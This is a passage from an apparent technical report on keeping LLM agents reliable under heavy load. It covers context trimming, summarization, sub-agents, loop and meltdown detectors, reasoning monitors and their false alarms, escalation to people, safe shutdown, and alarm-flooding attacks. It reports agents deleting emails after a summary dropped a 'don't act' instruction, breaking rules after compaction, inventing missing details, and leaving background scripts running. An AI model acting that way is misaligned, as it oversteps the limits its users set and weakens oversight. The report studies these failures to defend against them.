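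Length alone doesn't explain the whole decline. A larger version of the exam task also has more exams to record, and one wrong row fails the task. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had context windows of 200,000 and 130,000 tokens, so the harness dropped the oldest text when a run outgrew them. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably start to fail at larger sizes.

Zeng, Huang and He then tried six ways to recover the lost accuracy at 128,000 tokens:

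| What the harness does | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Removes old tool calls and outputs | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Removes old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Summarizes the history | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Tells the agent how much context is left | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Lets the agent keep notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
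| Lets the agent call tools from a script | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

Each figure comes from 75 task versions, so chance could explain most of the smaller differences. The evidence is strongest for scripts because they helped every model. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with scripts, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the feature. GPT-5.2 with scripts still scored far below the 72.0% it reached on the smallest tasks.

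The table probably understates the effect of removing or summarizing text. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the harness did this only once the context reached 200,000 tokens, but their ordinary runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000, so many runs may never have reached that threshold.

### Returning less from each tool

The simplest way to keep text out of the context is to request less of it. A log search can return three fields instead of thirty, only the last ten minutes, or the first 50 matches. The agent can cut more by writing a short program that runs the queries, counts the errors on each machine and returns ten lines, so the raw log never enters the context. The program can also go through every page of results, which agents in LOCA-bench often failed to do without one.

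A shortened output may leave out the line that matters, and a mistake in the script can discard data without any error message. The usual sign of either problem is a confident conclusion from partial results, as with the agent that checked only 100 products. Every shortened output should therefore give the total number of results, as in "Showing 50 of 2,140 errors", and explain how to get the rest.

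When the owner can't change a tool, the harness can shorten its output. *Tool-space Interference* (Easterbrook and Payne) recommends intercepting long responses before they reach the model. But the harness shouldn't rely on a tool's error flag to decide what to keep. In Microsoft's survey, 5,983 responses had no error flag, and GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of them as describing errors.

Too many tools can also cause trouble. Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where adding a reasonable tool or agent makes the whole system worse. For example, an agent with a browser, a command line and a GitHub tool has three ways to work on the same code. If it switches to another version in the browser, the command line stays on the old one, and the agent may spend many steps trying to resolve the mismatch.

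Most servers in the survey offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 tools at a time and allows at most 128. Tool names also overlapped, with 32 servers offering a tool called "search". The survey counted these risks but didn't measure how much they harmed agents. Microsoft cites performance losses of up to 85% from large sets of tools and up to 91% from long responses, but these are the worst results from other studies.

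An owner who has reviewed the agent's events already has a list of the responses the agent needs to make. The agent could start with only the tools for those responses and for the checks that precede them.

### Storing full outputs outside the context

The harness can save each full output in a file or database and give the agent an extract and a reference number. Zhang and colleagues tested search agents that worked this way. Each page an agent found got a number, and the agent could reopen the page or search it for a phrase without repeating the web search.

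Keeping full tool outputs outside the context and showing the agent only extracts takes little storage and adds one tool call whenever the agent needs the details. In principle nothing is lost, provided the agent notices when an extract is incomplete. If it repeats queries whose results are already stored, or never opens a full result before acting, the extracts or their labels need to be improved. Each stored output should also have a timestamp, because a list of running servers from an hour ago may be wrong.

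Saving everything in one large file seems to help much less. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had a harness write the whole history to a file before each summary and tell the agent where to find it. This didn't improve results on any of their long tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, although that test used only three papers and two runs of each. A file with hundreds of thousands of tokens of mixed history is probably too awkward to search.

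### Hiding old outputs

A harness can also show the agent an output in full, then replace it with a placeholder several steps later while keeping the agent's reasoning and the record of its tool calls. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared this method with summarizing the older history on 500 software repair tasks. Both methods kept the latest ten turns unchanged. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per attempt.

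| Model | Everything kept | Old outputs hidden | History summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

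Both methods roughly halved the cost in four of the five rows, and only the last row has a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Hiding did about as well as summarizing and avoided the cost of writing summaries, which was up to 7.2% of the cost of an attempt. With Qwen3-Coder and Gemini 2.5 Flash, summaries also made runs 13% to 15% longer than hiding did, perhaps because they obscured signs of failure that would have made the agent stop.

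Hiding outputs first and summarizing only after a long run was 7% cheaper than hiding alone and 11% cheaper than summarizing alone, but the test covered only one model and 50 repairs.

Results from 2026 suggest that hiding works less well by itself when an agent has to keep track of its progress. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 enter 50 hotel bills in Microsoft's business software, where every tool output is a snapshot of a long form. They repeated the test five times.

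| What stays in the context | Bills entered completely | Tokens per test | Failures from using an outdated form | Failures from stopping too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 34 | 9 |
| Last five tool calls and outputs | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 6 | 18 |
| Last five, plus a short summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 4 | 3 |

When the full history stayed in the context, the agent confused old versions of the form with the current one. Removing the old versions fixed most of these errors but left the agent without a record of which items it had already entered. A short summary restored that record using very few tokens. The three approaches ranked in the same order for other kinds of expenses.

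The search experiments by Xia and colleagues also support combining methods. Hiding old outputs and summarizing when the context grew long raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy across three benchmarks from 54.4% to 62.9%, and GLM-4.7's from 51.8% to 60.2%. Summarizing alone nearly eliminated searches in which the model gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer. But on the hardest benchmark, it left 38% of Qwen3.5's searches unfinished after 100 rounds, compared with none when the harness kept everything.

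Strong models gain less from hiding old tool outputs. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest five outputs, the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 11.7 percentage points to a loss of 4.8. The largest gain came when a model of moderate ability used a good search tool. GPT-OSS-120B was already 79.4% accurate on one benchmark with nothing hidden. Hiding old outputs raised its accuracy by 0.1 points and added 69 tool calls per question. A jump in tool calls without better answers is therefore a sign that the harness hides too much.

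The number of outputs to keep also depends on the harness. When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved from one coding harness to another, keeping ten turns worked badly. The new harness left failed attempts in the history, and these used up the ten turns. Keeping 58 turns restored the earlier result.

Hiding outputs one at a time can cost more than keeping them all. A model provider can reuse stored text only up to the first change, so when the harness replaces an old output, the provider must process everything after it again at full price. For the 120 queries above, at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier ($8 per million tokens for new text and $0.20 for stored text), keeping all the outputs would cost about $10. Keeping only the latest ten and hiding one more after every query would cost about $36. Hiding 30 at once whenever 40 have accumulated would cost about $7. Stored text is forty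 times cheaper than new text at these prices, but Lindenbauer and colleagues described it as up to ten times cheaper when they measured their savings in 2025. The harness that Salle and colleagues used hides outputs only when this frees at least 20,000 tokens.

### Summarizing the history

Hiding tool outputs slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it, because the agent's own reasoning keeps accumulating. Most harnesses therefore summarize the history when hiding isn't enough. According to *CTXAgent* (2026), Claude Code trims old results and stores large ones elsewhere, then replaces the history with a structured summary when the window is nearly full. When Codex compacts its history, it keeps the user's most recent messages.

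*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out a drawback of each common schedule for summarizing context. A harness that waits to summarize until the context window is nearly full leaves the model working with outdated or mistaken text for many steps. One that summarizes at fixed intervals may interrupt a subtask and delete details the agent still needs. An agent that handles incidents could instead summarize when each incident closes.

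Two studies from late 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about how much harm summaries do. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped a successful run of each task partway, had one of twelve models summarize the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent solved only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summaries, which Claude Opus 5 wrote. Salle and colleagues, however, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well on long projects when the harness summarized at 160,000 tokens as when it waited until 380,000.

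*CompAct-Bench* was a harsher test. Early in a coding task, the history averaged 2,300 tokens, so the summary could be only about 230 tokens long. The agent also got only as many steps as the original run had left, so it had little chance to redo lost work. Some continuations might have run out of steps even with the full history.

The main difference, though, is probably where the agent's progress is stored. A coding agent's progress is in its files, which it can reread, while a search agent's exists only in its context. In *CompAct-Bench*, success on coding tasks rose from 64.0% with an early summary to 86.1% with a late one, while success on search tasks fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. An agent diagnosing a server failure is closer to the search agent, since what it has checked and ruled out isn't saved to disk. Updating an incident log as it works would give it something to reread.

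The way a run fails helps identify what was wrong with the summary. Agents more often repeated finished work when the summary omitted important information, and more often stopped early with a wrong answer when it stated a guess as fact.

A summary can be dangerous if it leaves out an instruction about what the agent must not do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but told it, "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before the first summary. After the summary, when the researchers sent a message such as "continue", the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Across the study's larger tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions.

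That agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an older open model, but newer models have the same weakness. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that a single summary raised rule violations from 0% to 30% across the models tested, and up to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. Violations of an organization's own rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety rules that models already follow from training. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, the first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating, and about two were missing after the tenth.

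In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), five models committed no violations when a summary kept the limits on what they could do, but many when it left those limits out. The violations came from the omission, not from shortening the context itself. The harness should store standing instructions separately and add them word for word after every summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had software pick out such instructions and attach them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them.

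Repeating a rule does not always prevent violations. When the same researchers restated the rule after a summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Some summaries described the task as deleting unwanted email, which contradicted the rule. If a deletion would do real harm, the delete tool itself should require the user's approval.

### Starting a fresh agent for each incident

The harness can avoid a shared history by giving each incident to a new agent with an empty context. That agent makes its own queries and returns a short report to a main agent. In the example with 40 alerts, each new agent would read at most 12,000 tokens of tool output at once. Together, the 40 agents would process under a million tokens instead of 29 million, though each would also read its instructions and tool descriptions. Reports of 300 tokens each would add only 12,000 tokens to the main agent's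 context.

How well delegating to other agents works depends heavily on the model. Of the seven methods that Xia and colleagues compared, handing searches to separate agents had the highest average accuracy for Qwen3.5 (64.9%) and the lowest for GLM-4.7 (57.5%), though even that was better than keeping everything in one context. In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in Anthropic's Claude Agent harness, which lets it start other agents, than in a simple one (26.7% against 34.0%). It started many agents without the tools they needed, had to do the work itself and in some cases invented the missing details. Newer models may delegate better, and the harness can remove the risk of missing tools by assigning them itself.

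Separate agents can also miss a common cause. Suppose a faulty network switch sets off all 40 alerts. One agent sees a slow database and restarts it, another sees a failed payment and retries it, and none notices that every affected machine uses the same switch. Several similar reports within a few minutes, or two agents changing the same system, are signs of this failure.

Grouping related alerts before assigning them prevents some of these cases. Each report could also list the affected machines, the time of the first error and the causes already ruled out, and the main agent could compare reports before it allows any repair. Both steps are proposals, and the comparison would delay urgent repairs.

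### Matching the method to the load

These methods all reduce how much accumulates in the context, but an agent that can't keep up with new events also needs a way to shorten or divide the work.

| Method | Load it relieves | Load it can increase | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return less from the tool | Volume | Arrival-rate pressure, if the agent has to query again | Conclusions from the first page of results |
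| Process outputs in a script | Volume and item count | None in particular | Totals that don't match the source |
| Store full outputs outside | Volume | Arrival-rate pressure, from extra calls to reopen results | Repeated queries, or results the agent never opens |
| Hide old outputs | Volume | Arrival-rate pressure, from repeated tool calls | More calls without better answers, or stopping early |
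| Summarize the history | Volume | Arrival-rate pressure, from writing summaries and redoing lost work | Repeated work, guesses treated as facts, or broken rules |
| Start a fresh agent per incident | Volume and item count, and arrival rate if the agents run in parallel | Item count for the main agent, if there are many reports | Similar reports with different causes, or conflicting repairs |

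## Detecting overload and responding to it

Input shaping can keep the load within the agent's limit in an ordinary hour, but the load may still exceed it in the worst hour of the year. The harness then has to detect that the agent is falling behind and change what the agent does. Researchers have tested some detection methods and some responses, but nobody appears to have tested the full sequence proposed here on an agent while raising the event rate.

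### What to measure while the agent runs

During a load test, the tester knows which planted events the agent missed, but nobody knows this for live traffic, so the harness has to rely on indirect signs of overload.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Events arriving per minute | Load above the tested limit, before any harm | Five hard events can take longer than fifty easy ones |
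| Events waiting | Whether the agent is keeping up | The queue looks empty if the harness puts every event straight into the context |
| Age of the oldest urgent event | How close the agent is to missing a deadline | A wrong priority hides the event |
| Share of events marked as handled with no action | Skimming or giving up | Many events need no action, so only a change from the usual share matters |
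| Repeated tool calls | Looping | Waiting for a slow job also produces repeated calls |
| Events resolved per hour | Disengagement or drift | The figure also falls when little arrives |
| Spending per resolved event | Loops and growing contexts | One hard incident may be worth the money |

The harness should collect these figures itself, because an agent that is losing track of its work may also misjudge how well it is doing.

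An agent that marks an event as handled without taking any action resembles an operator who acknowledges an alarm without understanding it. The event review has already recorded the response each type of event needs, so the harness can check whether the agent made the matching tool call.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested similar checks on agents that ran small models. One check recalculated the agent's final total from its tool outputs, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of the failed runs without flagging any of the 63 successful ones. A statistical monitor trained on healthy runs caught 54% and wrongly flagged 17%. On 120 later runs, the checks caught 93% of failures with no false alarms. However, these tasks had a fixed list of required calls, which an open-ended investigation doesn't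 have.

An even simpler check tested only whether the agent's last step was empty or a tool call with no answer after it. It caught all seven runs in which an agent had silently stopped, and flagged none of the others. Seven cases is a small sample, but the check takes almost no resources to run.

### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving overload

With a single threshold for starting and ending the overload state, the harness would keep switching it on and off, like a tank alarm without a deadband. If postponing minor work cut the queue from 20 events to 19, the harness would end the overload state, release the minor work and declare overload again within a minute.

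The safety system in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant uses separate thresholds for the same reason. One of its interlocks (automatic protective actions) stops the reactor's heater at 348 kelvin. The interlock stays on until the temperature has fallen below 345 kelvin and someone then requests a reset.

An agent with a five-minute deadline for urgent events might enter overload mode when an urgent event has waited two minutes, or when arrivals have exceeded the tested limit for two minutes. It might leave that mode only after ten minutes with arrivals under the limit and no urgent event waiting longer than 30 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, and the owner should test them on recorded traffic before using them.

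The harness needs a plan for releasing postponed work, or that work will cause the next overload. If 60 events have piled up and the agent handles five a minute while three new ones arrive each minute, it has room for two old ones a minute. The harness should release them at that rate, which clears the backlog in half an hour.

### A detector that measures the variety of tool calls

An agent can also break down while handling a single event with nothing else waiting, and the queue won't show it. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) proposed a detector for what they call meltdown, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent tool outputs. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, and recorded 23,392 runs. With a basic harness, the models completed 76% of the tasks that take a person up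 to five minutes and 52% of those that take two hours or more.

The detector looks at the agent's last five tool calls and calculates their entropy, a measure of variety:

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of the five calls that went to each tool. It raises an alert when H exceeds a threshold and has also risen by more than a set margin since five steps earlier. Khanal and colleagues set both numbers automatically from 1,590 runs on short tasks. The threshold came out at 1.711 bits and the margin at zero, so any rise is enough.

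| Last five calls | H in bits | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All to one tool | 0 | No |
| Three to one tool, two to another | 0.97 | No |
| Two each to two tools, one to a third | 1.52 | No |
| Two to one tool, one each to three others | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 (1.61 with natural logarithms) | Yes |

In practice, the detector fires when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls and its calls were less varied just before. A tight loop on one tool has zero entropy, so it never triggers an alert. According to the paper, strong models trigger alerts partly by calling the same tool repeatedly with small changes, but such calls lower the entropy. A competent programmer's routine of listing a folder, reading a file, editing it and running the tests can trigger an alert.

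On the longest tasks, the detector fired in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs, 13% of MiniMax M2.5's and 4% of Kimi K2.5's. It almost never fired for the other seven models. Yet DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 were among the most successful models, completing 80% and 83% of those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes get out of control. Another possible explanation is that these models use a wider range of tools. The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has yet labelled which runs actually broke down. The percentages are therefore alert rates, and the true meltdown rates could be much higher or lower.

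A repetition check would complement this detector. The same study used one to save money, ending a run if the agent called the same tool with the same arguments three times in six steps. This catches an agent that repeats one call or alternates between two. But an agent that cycles through three calls, each to a different tool, escapes both detectors, because each call appears only twice in any six steps and the entropy peaks at 1.52. Checking for three identical calls in nine steps would catch it.

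A wider window will also flag more agents that have good reason to keep checking on a slow job. Most of these checks become unnecessary if the agent has a tool that pauses until something changes, like the one Maldaner and colleagues tested. Any remaining repeats are then a stronger sign of a problem.

Khanal and colleagues also tested whether a notepad would make agents more reliable. The agent could add notes at any time, and the harness put all of them into every prompt. On the longer tasks, the notepad helped none of the ten models. Kimi K2.5's score, a weighted share of the subtasks it completed, fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral 24B's fell from 0.71 to 0.58. Two other models lost 0.06 and 0.08, and six changed by 0.03 or less. Writing notes uses up steps, and the notes make the context longer. This is consistent with the hotel-bill experiment, where a short summary helped GPT-5, because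 that summary replaced old text and the notepad only added to it.

### Monitors that judge the agent's reasoning

Counting tool calls can't show whether an agent's reasoning still makes sense. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) built two monitors that try to judge this. After every second step, the first prompts the agent's own model to classify the last three steps as progressing, looping, drifting or stuck, and inserts short advice if something is wrong. The second uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, so it needs no extra call to the model.

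In the paper's headline result, the first monitor cut repetition by 52% to 62% and added about 11% to the running time, but this comes from two sessions on one task, a discussion of the liar paradox. Across six tasks, the same monitor raised the quality score by an average of only 0.05 standard deviations and didn't reduce repetition. The probe raised the score by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, but its results varied so much between tasks that the average means little. On three of the six tasks, neither monitor did better than no monitor.

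Khan and Khan recommend such monitors for loop-prone tasks and advise against them for structured tasks. Their results by task don't really support this. Performance improved on one of the two loop-prone tasks and got worse on the other, and with the first monitor the same was true of the two structured tasks.

The rest of the evidence is also weak. The probe learned from 35 examples labelled by the first monitor, and the model being tested graded its own work. Neither of two much smaller models improved, even when the monitor intervened. The study is a reasonable demonstration that the idea can work, but it provides little evidence about overloaded agents, because its agents wrote six-step answers without tools or incoming events.

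General-purpose models also raise far too many false alarms when they judge another agent's run as it unfolds. In *AgentForesight* (2026), GPT-4.1 flagged 86% of the runs in which nothing had gone wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 69%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 43%. A small model trained for the job flagged 2.4%. But a monitor trained on one agent may not work on another. One of Dubey's monitors, calibrated on a Qwen model, flagged 75% of healthy runs when the agent ran on Llama instead.

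False alarms also add up over a long run. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, an agent that goes through 100 checks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends measuring false alarms per task rather than per check. However, a strict limit on false alarms can keep a monitor silent. The monitor in *PrefixGuard* (2026) had thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of successful runs, but it never raised an alert in 25 of its 48 trials. An owner should test a quiet monitor on a few recorded failures before trusting it.

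### Warning early and detecting late

An alarm that leaves time to prevent an agent's failure is more useful than one that sounds afterward, but both count the same in the usual accuracy scores. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs a monitor can do: classify a finished response as good or bad, detect a failure that has already begun, and warn before it begins.

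The test used three small open models that sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A rule that flags every response that hits the limit classified the finished responses almost perfectly, but it was useless as a warning because by then the loop had used up the full allowed length.

The researchers then set each monitor to raise an alarm on at most about 5% of healthy responses and checked how often its first alarm came before the loop started.

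| Share of flagged loops with an alarm before the start | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms at random | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Rule that counts repeated phrases | 14% | 30% | 7% |
| Probe that reads the model's activations | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Typical timing of the probe's first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

The repetition rule detected most loops but gave advance warning less often than chance, because nothing repeats until the loop has gone round once. The probes gave real warnings on two of the models, but the Llama probe's rate fell from 59% to 20% on prompts from sources that the probes hadn't trained on. A lead of 172 tokens is also only a few sentences, which is enough for software to stop the response and try again but far too short for a person to step in. Probes also need the model's activations, which companies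 that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) suggests a more general limit on detection. In its dialogues and agent runs, only a few turns were highly relevant to the final failure, and they tended to come late.

Overload from a high arrival rate is much easier to foresee than a breakdown in reasoning. Suppose an agent handles five events a minute in order of arrival, each event has a five-minute deadline, and events start arriving at eight a minute. After eight minutes, 24 events are waiting, so the next one to arrive gets its response just as its deadline expires. The first missed deadline therefore comes about 13 minutes after the rise began. A harness that monitors the arrival rate can react within a minute or two. If it reacts only to a missed deadline, 39 events will already be in the queue.

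### Postponing minor work and blocking irreversible actions

Once the harness has detected overload, it can respond in five steps, from the least disruptive to the most:

1. Postpone low-priority work.
2. Block actions that nobody can undo.
3. Restart the agent from saved state.
4. Hand urgent work to a person with a short summary.
5. Shut the agent down safely.

It should move to the next step when the current one hasn't helped within a set time. Some faults justify skipping steps. For example, postponing its newsletters won't help if the agent has already deleted the wrong files.

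When alarms came too fast, the pipeline operators postponed minor work, which is called load shedding. In the example above, suppose two of the eight events a minute are urgent. If the agent works in order of arrival, an urgent event that arrives after the queue has grown for ten minutes waits another six. If urgent events go first, each waits a few seconds, and the agent still has time for three of the six minor events each minute. The harness should store the other minor events outside the context with their deadlines, and return any that are about to become urgent to the queue.

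The next step is to block irreversible actions, because an overloaded agent is more likely to act on incomplete information. The harness could refuse deletions, payments and mass emails until the overload ends, or require a person's approval for them. The block should be built into the tools, since a written instruction may be lost when the harness summarizes the history. It shouldn't cover every irreversible action, because doing nothing can also cause permanent harm. While the orders database is down, the shop loses sales every minute, so the agent should still be able to switch to the standby.

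### Checks on actions in a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz tested finer controls than a simple block. Their 22-alarm plant had 11 independent interlocks, which the agents had no power to override. The software rejected any command that was malformed or out of range, and then applied one of five policies:

- No further check.
- Review by a second call to the same model.
- A simulation of the next 30 minutes with and without the action.
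- Fixed rules, which required the agent to cite recorded evidence, name the hazard, and show that it had the authority to act and had followed the procedure.
- The fixed rules plus a simulation.

The table gives the number of plant stops in the 20 fault scenarios, compared with 18 when no agent acted.

| Model | No check | Model review | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
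| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the agent could act again every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it decided once when the fault appeared and again only after a new urgent alarm or pump failure.

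Most of the benefit came from having an agent that acted at all. For the three stronger models in the lower rows, the checks changed the count by at most two, which could easily be chance because each scenario ran only once. The checks seem to have mattered more for the weakest model and when GPT-5 nano could keep intervening. The results give little reason to use review by the same model, which coincided with more stops in two rows and fewer in only one.

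In four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama 3.2 3B did nothing when unchecked, but it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes when it had to fill in the form that the rules required. The form may have led it to a usable action, in which case the rules' benefit came from the prompt as much as from the check.

An unchecked action can be worse than no action. When a vessel was leaking, GPT-5 nano lowered its target level, which made the controls drain it faster. The plant stopped at minute 23 instead of minute 46. In follow-up trials on selected failures, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini often kept proposing to pump out more liquid while the vessel was draining, even though they had the relevant readings.

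In four scenarios the condenser lost its cooling, and no single action available to the agents would have kept the plant within its limits. An agent's list of responses should therefore include handing over control when none of its available actions will work.

Checks also take time, which matters for an agent that is already behind. GPT-5 nano averaged 8 seconds per decision with no check, 28 with the rules and 118 with the simulation. The delay didn't affect the results because the simulated plant paused while the agents decided, but in a real plant it could matter a great deal. In the fastest scenario, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes after a pump failed, and Qwen3 8B took 5.6 minutes per decision with the simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz didn't vary the alarm rate, so the effect of slow checks during a flood is unknown.

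### Restarting from saved state

If the agent is looping or its context is full of failed attempts, telling it to try again may not help. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this with two probabilities. In its example from software repair, a first attempt succeeds 76.1% of the time, but a retry with the failed attempt still in the context succeeds only 11.3% of the time. The chance of success within three attempts is

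1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 81%

if the old context stays, and

1 − 0.239³ = 99%

if every attempt starts clean. The second figure is too optimistic, since it assumes that a task the agent has just failed is no harder than average. The direction is plausible, though, and it agrees with Xia and colleagues' finding that old reasoning can do harm.

A full restart also throws away good work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier point instead. The software saves the context and files at every step. An agent that gets stuck writes down what it learned from the failed attempt, chooses a saved point and resumes from that point. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both succeeded more often with this method than when they restarted with notes or carried on.

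Rewinding restores only files, however. As Zhuang and colleagues point out, it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, which make up most of an agent's work when it answers email or manages servers. The saved state must therefore list the actions already taken, or the restarted agent may refund the same customer twice. It must also include the open events with their deadlines, the postponed events and the standing instructions.

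The restarted agent should learn what went wrong, but perhaps not in much detail. Dubey rolled 55 failed runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Retrying from there fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. Giving it the details of the error, which often included the correct answer, fixed 36%. The gap between the last two figures could be due to chance, but the extra detail wasn't necessary.

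An agent may also need to refresh old readings. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) found that fetching them again rescued some tasks and harmed others. A selective refresh policy raised the success rate by three percentage points over 300 runs, and the gain was largest when the readings were badly out of date.

Restarting an agent can't repair a broken tool or stop an ongoing flood. In Dubey's tests, agents that were looping or had hit a series of tool errors didn't recover after a retry, because the tool returned the same bad result. Stopping early was more useful, and a limit on repeats ended the loops after 10 steps instead of 30. Repeated advice can also be a problem, since every warning adds text to the context. The recovery system in *Sentry* (2026) adds nothing while the agent is making progress. It sends an invalid action back with the required format, and gives written advice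 only when it finds repetition, stalled work or faulty reasoning.

### Handing over without flooding the person

A person who takes over needs to know what is wrong, what the agent has done, and what they must decide and by when. For the online shop, a summary might read: "The orders database has been unreachable since 14:05. The agent switched to the standby at 14:08, but errors continue. The cause may be a network fault. You have until 14:20 to decide whether to close the checkout." The summary can link to the 80 individual errors.

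Even well-summarized handovers can overwhelm someone if too many arrive together. If each takes three minutes, 40 handovers are two hours of work, and the agent's queue has moved to someone slower. The plants' figures are a sensible starting point because the recipient is a person. An average of one or two handovers every ten minutes would be a full load for someone with other duties.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent staff more requests than they could answer promptly. The cars aren't language-model agents, but they also ask people for help when they are unsure. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut. Requests spiked and formed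 a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

A request from a single car is a sensible precaution, but the power cut caused trouble by making many cars send requests at once. According to an article from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case. An owner with many agents should similarly group handovers by cause before they reach anyone, and let one answer apply to the whole group.

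The owner should also decide in advance what happens if nobody replies. Waymo's remedy was partly to reduce the need for replies, with a planned update to let its cars cross such junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. That reduces the load on staff but removes a check, so an agent's owner should skip the check only for actions that have proved safe or that someone can reverse.

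### Shutting down safely

If nobody can take over in time, the harness should stop the agent in a way that leaves its work in a known state. Smart Cities Dive reports that during the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A car that stopped where it was could have blocked a junction.

For an agent, the harness would first stop delivering new events and either let the current action finish or cancel it. It would then check for processes still running outside the model, such as the two endless background scripts that the agent Ash left running in Shapira and colleagues' study. Urgent events would go to the person on call or to fixed rules, such as an automatic switch to the standby database. These rules should run on separate software, as the interlocks in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant do, so that they still work if the agent and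 its harness fail together.

The agent should stay off until a person has found out why it stopped and asked for the reset. It can then take urgent events first, followed by the postponed work at a rate it can handle.

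## Whether an attacker could flood an agent on purpose

Researchers acting as attackers have made agents run up large bills and fail tasks they would otherwise have finished. Criminals have used floods to hide an important message or a second attack from people, but nobody appears to have shown that this works on an agent.

### Floods of false alarms around 2001

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic and raises an alarm when a packet matches the pattern of a known attack. Snort, a free system, used public patterns, so anyone could create harmless packets that matched them. Giovanni, in *Fun with Packets*, describes a program called Stick that did this automatically. Its packets had random source addresses and set off more than 450 alarms in two seconds. The target was the staff who read the alarms. Giovanni argues that organizations hire just enough people to handle the usual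 number of alarms, so a flood leaves nobody free to find the one real attack.

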